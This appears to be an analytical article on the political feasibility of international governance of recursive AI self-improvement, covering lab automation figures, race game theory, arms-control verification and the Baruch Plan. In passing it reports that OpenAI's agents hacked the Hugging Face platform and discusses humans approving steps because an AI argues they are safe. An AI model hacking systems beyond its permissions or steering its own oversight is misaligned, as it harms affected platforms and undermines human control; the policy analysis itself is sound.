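# The political feasibility of international governance of self-improving AI

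## Self-improving AI and what a regime would have to limit

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which in turn help to build still better ones. By late 2026, part of this loop is routine at the leading AI companies, where models write most of the code and run many of the experiments used to develop the next models. Several governments and companies have called for limits on the process. Because the developers compete across borders, most of the far-reaching proposals involve an international regime, meaning a set of rules that states accept and the bodies that monitor and enforce them. Whether states would accept such a regime and comply with it depends heavily on what the rules would limit.

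### A matter of degree

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea of self-improving AI in 1965. He wrote that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow (quoted in Conitzer, 2026, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*). In the 2000s, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky added the idea of a "seed AI", a modest program able to read and rewrite its own source code, according to two computer scientists at the University of Galway writing in *Stuff*.

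At the low end of recursive self-improvement (RSI), a researcher asks a model for some training code and checks the result. Further along, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) run whole experiments that people have chosen. In full RSI, the extreme case, AI systems build their successors without human direction or understanding. A related term, automated AI R&D, means AI systems doing AI research and engineering instead of people. RSI is the loop that forms when the results of that work improve the systems doing it.

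It is difficult to decide where on this range to set a limit. Conitzer describes a working group at an October 2026 event that was asked to list the conditions under which RSI should go ahead, and soon found that it had to clarify what it meant by the term. If RSI includes any process in which AI speeds up some steps and people do the others, it has already begun. If it requires that people play no part, a company could avoid the limit by having staff approve each step, even when they approve only because the AI argues that the step is safe. In *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects RSI to arrive through many compounding improvements and sees no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. A treaty on RSI may have no event to forbid that is comparable to the explosion in a nuclear test.

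### How far AI already builds AI

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure only quantity. In a March poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would have without it.

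Claude is much better at carrying out research than at choosing what research to do. In one recurring test, a model receives code that trains a small AI system and must make the code run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. To test judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction, and asked models for a better next step. A Claude judge, given the outcome of each session, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's in 64% of cases. For 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

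In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much of the company's AI development work Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, sorted them into a tree of 542 entries, and had Claude models grade them on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it did most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

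OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its staff worked until June 2026, but by mid-August they supplied 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI also reported that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. By November, agents were completing 46% of research tasks of two to four hours unaided but failing 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). There is a similar gap between how much AI produces and how independently it works at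 Google, where AI writes over 75% of production code but only 11.9% of code changes go through with little human interaction, according to 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field.

One of these companies, Anthropic, has also let an outside group study confidential data. The group, METR, is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and it used the data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). AP (2026) reported the main finding, that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

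### What researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. They covered whether and how AI would automate AI research, how companies would deploy such systems, and which risks and remedies the researchers saw.

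Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They disagreed about how it would unfold. Researchers at the frontier companies mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles, such as the difficulty of recognising a groundbreaking idea before it is proven. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable research systems for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether companies would release such models, half expected the models to stay internal and a fifth expected public release. Competitive advantage was the most common reason given for secrecy, and the need for revenue was the most common reason against it.

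Almost all the interviewees favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far automation has gone, but they disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a large response from developers or governments if crossed. Several doubted that anyone could write a good red line, because a threshold precise enough to enforce, such as a benchmark score, becomes a poor measure of the danger. One frontier researcher thought it would be "a nightmare to get people to verify" that they were complying.

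The sample was not random, and ten of the 25 participants came through referrals and professional contacts, so the count of 20 is weak evidence about the field as a whole. The interviews also predate nearly all the figures in the previous section. The objections to red lines are less dated than the head counts because they concern how to write and check a rule, which faster models have not made easier.

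### Acceleration or bottleneck

Sceptics argue that the parts of research AI has not sped up will limit the pace of the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI made nine tenths of the work instantaneous and left the remaining tenth unchanged, the whole would go only ten times faster. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it. The company's own figures fit this pattern, though the comparison is rough because the baselines differ. Code per engineer rose eightfold, while staff estimated that output rose about fourfold and METR assessed that the pace of development rose about twofold. Eleven of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed named computing power as a possible constraint, and Naam (2026) made the sceptical case at length in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. The researcher Yang told Der Spiegel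 (2026) that current practice falls short of genuine RSI because people still choose what to improve and AI still judges its own results poorly.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives the disagreement a mathematical form. The model defines a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χa / σ

Here *a* is the gain in research productivity that a small improvement in AI could bring, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Improvements compound from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Suppose *a* is 1.5 and σ is 1. If half the gain survives, R is 0.75 and the improvements fade. If the company automates its reviews and χ rises to 0.8, R becomes 1.2, even though the underlying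 model is no more capable.

Existing evaluations do not yet supply the quantities in the formula, so nobody can say whether R for the industry is above or below 1. The model is still useful for thinking about rules. In its simplest version, extra computing power speeds up progress without changing R, which implies that a cap on computing would slow the process but leave any self-amplification in place. Fast progress is also poor evidence that R exceeds 1, and progress may look ordinary for a while after R passes 1. When improvements spread between laboratories, R can exceed 1 for the industry as a whole while staying below 1 for every company, so limits on individual companies could miss the crossing. The model also partly supports the sceptics, because σ rises as research gets harder, and a period of compounding can end by itself.

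### Why the process is hard to govern

Companies can use a model to automate AI R&D before they release it, so a rule that applies at release comes too late if a company has already spent months using the model to build the next one. Before release, outsiders depend on what the company lets them see. METR had more access than most, but Anthropic still redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep information from other AI developers. An inspector working for a rival government would presumably meet more resistance.

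The process also uses the same chips as everything else an AI company does. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra class of models after preliminary signs that Astra might have critical hacking capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the studied training workloads fell by 59.2%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the decline. OpenAI concluded that computing power freed by a restriction will naturally flow to other research. OpenAI was enforcing its own rule on itself, whereas a government trying to limit research in a foreign data centre would have to tell forbidden training from permitted training on identical hardware. Anthropic considers training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos.

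Anthropic reports that the length of task that models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate it would increase 64-fold during a two-year negotiation, so the systems could be of a different kind by the time diplomats signed an agreement. The arms-control regimes that Anthropic cites as precedents took decades to build. Negotiators still have some time, because each cycle of improvement requires human approval and lengthy training and so takes months or years, according to the Galway article in Stuff. Some proposals would write that delay into law, for instance by requiring a waiting period before a new model may help to build the next.

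### Political feasibility and how to judge it

A measure is politically feasible if the actors whose consent it requires could be brought to adopt it and keep to it. Even a wise and technically sound measure can fail this test. Whether states can agree on a measure, check compliance and enforce it are separate questions, but failure on one often leads to failure on the others. For example, a government that cannot check its rival's conduct has little reason to sign. The questions still need separate answers because the remedies differ. A government that cannot see into its rival's data centres needs better monitoring rather than a sincere promise, but better monitoring will not persuade a government that wants to win a race.

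Fairly few actors could block a regime in practice. The United States has legal authority over the companies that Field and colleagues count as the frontier: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. China has legal authority over the strongest developers outside the United States. The companies themselves also matter because they hold the expertise and the internal records. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A third group controls the hardware supply, above all Taiwan, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, and the Netherlands, whose firm ASML builds the machines that print them.

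Anthropic notes that a credible pause must also settle what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Such details decide many of the cases that follow, and five questions bring them out:

1. Who must agree? One legislature can pass a domestic law, while a treaty may need Washington, Beijing and several parliaments.
2. What does the measure limit? It may be chips, the computing power spent on research, the capability of a model, or the use of AI in building other AI.
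3. Who checks? Verification, the means by which one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it, may rest with the company, a national agency or foreign inspectors.
4. What happens to a violator? Penalties run from fines to trade sanctions and, in some proposals, force.
5. How much time does the measure gain? A delay of a few months helps only if someone can use those months, and a delay that binds one side may hand the lead to the other.

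## Why sceptics expect governments to fail

Doubts that governments could manage advanced AI predate the systems that now cause concern. Sceptics argue that governments know too little and move too slowly, and that each state gains by racing while its rivals hold back. They add that inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may endanger the other, and that most treaties have not done what their drafters intended. Each argument has a serious reply, and some replies suggest how to design a regime less likely to fail.

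### Expertise and speed

In *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser gave several reasons to think they would not. He then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He wrote that otherwise smart people said unreasonable things about AI safety, that elites had mishandled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War, and that AI might arrive too suddenly for anyone to prepare.

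He then set out an "argument for hope", crediting its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. In this argument, visible signals will probably precede advanced AI, because performance in most areas of AI improves smoothly. Elites who see the signals will probably take safety measures, as they did against asteroids, and those measures will probably suffice. Muehlhauser was not convinced. He put the chance of no visible signals above 10%, expected the measures to fall short, and noted that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning. In a follow-up post, *Elites and AI*, he answered his own question with "probably not".

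The hopeful premise that there would be warning signs has held up well, since AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI carries out. The dispute is now about whether governments will act on such warnings, and the evidence on that is mostly historical. For MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), Jonah Sinick looked for past events that resembled the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with human-level ability across most tasks. He and Muehlhauser wanted cases in which an unfamiliar threat arrived at an unpredictable time, required global coordination and long preparation, endangered the whole world, and gave policymakers a strong personal reason to act. Climate change fitted poorly because they expected most of the harm to fall on poor people in poor countries.

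The 2008 financial crisis was a closer parallel to AI. It hurt most businesses and workers and many people in power, yet those in power failed to prevent it. Sinick saw two causes that could recur with AI. Senior officials were overconfident and neglected unlikely disasters, for example when they ignored the regulator Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing. Some risks also fell outside every agency's remit, so each agency could leave them to somebody else. He called the episode "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers will cope. MIRI acknowledged that his investigation was shallow, and it relied on a single book by a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve.

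MIRI also noted a case that may point the other way. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) recounts how a British team reported severe thinning over Antarctica in 1985. For years NASA had held data showing the same thinning, but its quality-control software had flagged the readings as errors. Industry resistance then collapsed within two years, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Governments can evidently act quickly once a measurement confirms the danger, although chemists had published a warning about CFCs in 1974. CFCs were also a small product line, and substitutes seemed likely, whereas AI is central to the plans of the largest companies in the world.

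Governments have far fewer resources for overseeing AI than developers have for building it. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, cites an estimate of $527 billion for capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026. The European Union allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House estimates is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. Most regulators cannot test frontier models independently, so they rely on what developers report or on access that developers grant voluntarily. The spending comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty, since an inspector does not need to match the budget of the firm it inspects. Regulators' shortage of expertise is harder to dismiss, because AI companies are hiring the same people.

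Legislatures act slowly, and more money would not make them faster. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that Congress can take several years to act, while in the same period AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses. He worried that even the measures then gaining support were at least a year behind the technology. Acting earlier is also risky. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. Amodei says that this has happened several times with Anthropic's own voluntary safety rules, which a company can revise far more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

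Amodei proposes legislating in stages. The first laws, in California, New York and Illinois, dealt with transparency, including disclosure of safety procedures. He argues that binding tests should follow now that the risks are clearer, run by an aviation-style regulator or by private evaluators authorised by the government. He also thinks that visible harms and a public backlash have made policymakers unusually willing to act. He heads a company that these rules would bind, so he has an interest in what they require, but his point about timing does not depend on that interest. Legislating in stages helps more with ignorance than with slowness, since each stage may need another vote unless the first law lets an agency tighten the rules. Delays are longer under a treaty, because every party may have to approve each revision.

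### The incentive to race

A well-informed government might still choose to race. Amodei, who favours regulation, suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A leader who believes this will hesitate to sign any agreement that might let a rival get ahead.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how far the idea of an AI race has spread in Washington. In 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a programme to develop AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In March 2026, Chatham House saw little reason for either leading power to sign an enforceable agreement. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home. Chatham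 House judged that China cannot accept outside access to confidential training processes and model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned.

The incentive to race may be weaker than the rhetoric implies. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, in which case American talk of a race could help create one. They also report that some analysts think espionage would quickly erode any lead. Their main argument is that racing endangers both the winner and the loser, because either state could lose control of the system it builds. How much this shared danger changes a government's calculation depends on how large the danger is, and a simple game shows exactly how.

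### A two-state game

The Prisoner's Dilemma captures the sceptics' case about incentives. Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their work on self-improving AI or to race, and leave catastrophe out for now. If both restrain, each receives a payoff of 3. If both race, each receives 2, because racing is expensive and neither gains a lead. If only one races, it receives 4 and its rival receives 1. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, because 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 1. Both states therefore race and receive 2, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both restrained.

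Now suppose that if either state races, there is a probability *d* of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. This multiplies the expected value of every outcome that involves racing by 1 − *d*, while mutual restraint is still worth 3. The table shows the expected values for one state.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 3 | 1 − d |
| **State races** | 4(1 − d) | 2(1 − d) |

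If a state expects its rival to restrain, its expected payoff is 3 from restraint and 4(1 − *d*) from breaking away. Restraint is therefore better when *d* exceeds 0.25. Above that level mutual restraint is stable, meaning that neither state gains by abandoning it alone. At a *d* of 0.4, for instance, a state that broke away would expect only 2.4.

Mutual racing is also stable. A state that expects its rival to race gets 1 − *d* if it holds back and 2(1 − *d*) if it races, so racing is twice as good for any *d* below 1. At a *d* of 0.4, both states could settle into a race worth 1.2 to each, and either would get only 0.6 by stopping alone. The danger means that neither state gains by racing against a restrained rival, but each still needs assurance that the other will hold back.

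The amount of assurance can be calculated. Let *p* be the probability that a state assigns to its rival's restraint. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 3p + (1 − p)(1 − d), and racing has one of (1 − d)(2 + 2p). Restraint is the better bet when

p > (1 − d) / 3d

A state must be about 78% confident in its rival when *d* is 0.3, 50% when *d* is 0.4, and 33% when *d* is 0.5. Governments that fear catastrophe more can therefore cooperate on weaker evidence. Better inspection can make up for a lower estimate of the danger, provided that *d* is above 0.25.

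Disagreement about *d* is harder to manage. Suppose one government puts it at 0.1 and the other at 0.5, and each knows the other's view. The first would race even against a restrained rival, because it expects 3.6 from doing so. The second expects this. It estimates that it would then get 1 from racing and 0.5 from restraint, so it races too. The first now expects 1.8 and the second 1, which is less than either would expect from mutual restraint.

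A treaty could still deter the first government if the expected penalty for breaking it were above 0.6, the difference between 3.6 and 3. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty for each one caught would have to exceed 1.2. Enforcement can work even if the governments disagree about the danger, but the less worried government would first have to accept the penalties.

There is currently no agreed value for *d*. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Rendall and colleagues also expect policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, which amounts to a very low *d*. Chatham House sees a broader problem, that declining trust in media, governments and science makes it harder for states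 to agree on what counts as evidence.

### When a second racer adds danger

Conitzer reached similar conclusions in November 2026 with different payoffs. In his game, starting RSI brings a benefit of 1 to the player who starts it and expected damage of *r* to both players. If two efforts do twice the damage of one, starting RSI changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other player does. If *r* is 1/4, both players start and both gain. If *r* is 3/4, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both start and each ends up with −1/2. If *r* is 3/2, neither starts, because the damage a player would do to itself is greater than the benefit.

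The result changes if the second effort adds no danger, for instance because RSI ruins either everyone or nobody, no matter who starts it. With *r* at 3/2, it is now stable for both players to abstain, which gives each 0. It is also stable for both to start, which gives each −1/2, while a player who abstains alone gets −3/2. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after a story about hunters who catch the largest prey only if they all cooperate. The two-state game above has the same structure when *d* exceeds 0.25.

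Much therefore depends on whether a second racer adds to the risk of catastrophe. If each racer in the two-state game independently caused catastrophe with probability *d*, each state's payoff from mutual racing would be only 2(1 − d)². Once *d* exceeded 0.5, a state could gain by stopping alone, so mutual racing would no longer be stable. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two extremes. A government that says "they will do it anyway" implicitly assumes that its own programme adds little to the total risk, and it ought to defend that assumption.

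Conitzer prefers his own story to the stag hunt. Two tenants share a duplex that may be extremely flammable, and a candle in either half could burn down both. Each may light candles merely because the other will. Conitzer finds this odd, since leaving the candles unlit is the natural default, and suggests that habit explains it. The tenants grew used to tiny candles that did no harm, and then only very large ones were on sale. Similarly, AI developers have become used to everyone pressing ahead. If habit is the cause, a clear public line between ordinary AI development and RSI might help everyone revise their expectations, though such a line is hard to draw.

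In an older model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The danger tends to rise with the number of teams and the enmity between them. More surprisingly, it also rises as teams learn about one another's capabilities, whereas in the two-state game, information about the rival's restraint makes cooperation easier. The two results are compatible because proof that a rival is keeping a promise removes a reason to race, while news that it is close behind may encourage a state to cut corners. A good inspection system would therefore show whether states are keeping their promises and reveal as little as possible about their capabilities.

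### What inspection gives away

Arms races cost both sides a great deal, so both should prefer an arms control agreement that leaves them equally secure for less money. The usual explanation for why they seldom reach one is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find this explanation incomplete, because a state can prove its compliance by opening its territory to inspectors. They conclude that states refuse because it is difficult to let inspectors verify compliance without letting them learn other things too.

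In their model, state B can arm in secret and state A tries to find out. Each attempt by B succeeds with probability λ. Monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded with probability τ. B will not cheat secretly if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

*S* is the surplus the agreement creates, which A can use to reward B's compliance. *G* is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than under punishment, *k* is the cost of trying to build it, and δ is the weight B gives to the future. The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Better detection raises the left side, so an agreement needs a minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. This requirement becomes stricter when B could arm quickly or when the weapon would matter more.

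The security requirement sets a maximum level of monitoring. Inspectors who look for banned weapons may also learn where a base is vulnerable or how strong B's other forces are. Beyond some level of openness, A would gain more by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the agreement. If the minimum level of monitoring is above the maximum, no agreement can satisfy both states. Where inspection reveals nothing else of military use, the model implies that a deal is always possible, even if B could arm rapidly and A could respond only slowly. This is because perfect monitoring would leave A in no worse a position than without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of the race.

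Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows the problem at its worst. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The office charged with concealing weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials mostly took his resistance as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the United States led an invasion in 2003.

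Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, where spies could watch it. Civilian aircraft and their factories could switch quickly to military use, so limits on air power would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections, partly because they would have revealed to its rivals that its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

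AI research resembles the aircraft more than the battleships. The same chips serve customers and train new models, and an inspector who examined a training run closely enough to classify it might learn how to copy it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to limit a military competition without losing civilian uses of the same technology. Commercial secrecy adds to the difficulty, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's evidence showed.

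The negotiations that produced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 suggest how governments might agree on inspections while protecting their secrets. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not count them reliably. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and industrial processes. In the second round it proposed close inspection of a single production site, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership concluded that its generals' objections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting military strength. Both sides accepted that some violations might go undetected.

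Coe and Vaynman identify other conditions that ease the trade-off: a trusted third party that reports only whether a state is complying, better remote sensing, and more open societies. Satellites, for example, let the superpowers limit missiles in fixed silos without inspections under the SALT I agreements of the 1970s. Whether similar technical methods could work for AI is partly an engineering question. The historical evidence is limited because Coe and Vaynman chose three settings and explained them with one theory. Those settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off may not explain all of it. Still, the theory explains better than general mistrust why some arms were easier to limit than others in the same negotiations.

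### What treaties have achieved

Even if states reach an agreement, it may change little. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, reports a ten-year study of this question led by Steven Hoffman. His team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties, he wrote in an article for Democracy Without Borders. Only 82 evaluations gave enough detail to pool statistically. These covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with the co-author Mathieu Poirier. The team converted the results to a common scale so that it could compare, say, a change in child labour with a change in trade.

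Trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with an increase in child labour. This may be because repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

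Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only treaty design choice associated with better results, while oversight, transparency and complaint procedures were not. Many proposals for governing AI start with reporting and disclosure because states will accept these most readily, but on this evidence they will achieve little unless backed by penalties. Smaller negotiating groups also tended to do better, and Poirier told Nautilus that treaties with fewer than about five countries seemed to have more impact. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that this is because large groups weaken a text until everyone can accept it. An RSI regime could begin with very few parties, since few states control the leading developers and the supply of advanced chips.

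The study is weaker evidence against an AI treaty than its title implies. Even if treaties have no measurable effect on average, some may have succeeded, as the Montreal Protocol did. States do not sign treaties at random, so the treaties and signatories that researchers compare may have differed from the start. The study also included only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes SALT I and the INF Treaty. Both were bilateral when the superpowers signed them, and they are among the closest precedents for an agreement between the United States and China.

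Treaty effects were larger when researchers measured them around signing than when they measured them after ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiation, with its publicity and contact between officials, may change behaviour more than the legal obligation does. If so, talks on AI could be useful before they produce a binding text. However, a regime against RSI would have to last, and an effect that is strongest at signing would offer little protection several years later.

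### Waiting for a crisis

A Chatham House paper accepts much of this pessimism and argues that substantive, durable AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, when inaction would clearly do leaders more political harm than coordination. The crisis might be a financial market frozen by failing AI systems, an autonomous weapon that provokes a deadly response, or a failure that exposes how little control people have over a model. Chatham House expects such an event to speed up decisions and weaken vetoes, making coordination possible even if leaders have no more foresight than before.

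In the two-state game, a crisis could raise both governments' estimates of *d* at once, even if years of argument had not, and let each see that the other's had risen. Even so, the mutual race would remain stable, and the states would still need a way to reassure each other. This fits Chatham House's finding, from its case studies, that governance after a crisis works best when institutions, technical expertise and monitoring already exist. It cites the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. Chatham House does not regard crises as desirable, but it recommends drafting treaties in advance because crises tend to activate existing mechanisms rather than create new ones.

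A crisis may also come too late. The thesis depends on a disaster large enough to change minds but small enough to leave functioning governments behind, and the first serious failure of a self-improving system may not be that size. A smaller shock may change little. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger doubts that Cold War false alarms, when technical failures or human errors raised fears of imminent nuclear attack, made governments substantially more open to arms control. The July 2026 break-in, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, was also far milder than the crises Chatham House has in mind.

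Rules written in a hurry can be bad. Amodei worries about laws that target the wrong danger, and that risk is greater after a disaster, when legislators will be thinking about the accident that has just happened. An emergency could also push states to race if each concludes that only its own AI can protect it. Preparing a draft treaty in advance reduces the risk of bad rules, since officials can debate it calmly before they need it. It does less to prevent a race, which depends on whom governments blame for the emergency.

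Governments may also reach agreement by other routes. The ozone treaty followed a frightening measurement, before the worst harm had occurred, and New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) describes how leadership changes and social unrest can also make arms control possible. Shock has not always been enough to produce agreement. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima was about as clear a demonstration of danger as any technology has provided, but the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which the United States presented ten months later, failed.

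## The Baruch Plan and proposals for an international AI monopoly

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it proposed to hand them over to an international authority. The proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, failed in about six months, but it is the closest precedent for putting the development of advanced AI under a single world body. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study it as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology.

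### An authority to own the dangerous work

American officials raised the control of atomic energy at talks with the Soviet Union in Moscow in December 1945. The Soviets placed the subject last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, but Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission. To prepare an American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes formed a committee under David Lilienthal, who had run a public power agency, and Dean Acheson, Byrnes's deputy. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the committee's proposal, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, in March 1946.

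The consultants concluded that inspection alone could not work. Inspectors would have to tell permitted from forbidden uses of the same science, and the consultants expected disputes over the difference to cause the regime to fail, as Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager note in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024). They proposed instead that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the dangerous activities. It would run every uranium mine, refinery and plant that produced bomb material, and do its own research, including on weapons. Countries could still operate power stations, under licence and inspection, with "denatured" fuel that the consultants wrongly believed would be useless for bombs. Ownership would make cheating easier to recognise, because any national uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

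The consultants also proposed that the authority spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would be left with all of them if the system broke down. The United States would hand over information and facilities in stages and its bombs only at the end. The report set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present the plan. Baruch told the UN commission on 14 June 1946, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had changed the proposal so that violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. His version would also return mining and refining to private companies, and it would begin with a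 survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, a UN committee would oversee compliance, and the Security Council veto would remain. The United States would have had to disarm before it had good evidence that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

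By mid-1946 the Truman administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Historians believe the Soviets also never expected Washington to accept the Soviet plan. In December ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The superpowers' combined stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

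### Why the plan failed

The veto probably deserved little of the attention it got. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out at the time that if one country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by declaring war, whether or not a veto existed. But Baruch had stressed the issue so heavily to the American public that he had little room to compromise.

The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle. Wallace observed that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States wanted information about both before deciding whether to continue. If it withdrew after the survey, it would keep its bombs and know far more about the Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". A fairer order was hard to devise because the United States had weapons to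 give up, while the Soviet Union had mostly secrets.

Inspection posed the same trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. A survey thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have given it a list of Soviet targets, when several American generals favoured a preventive attack. Stalin opposed allowing any foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union.

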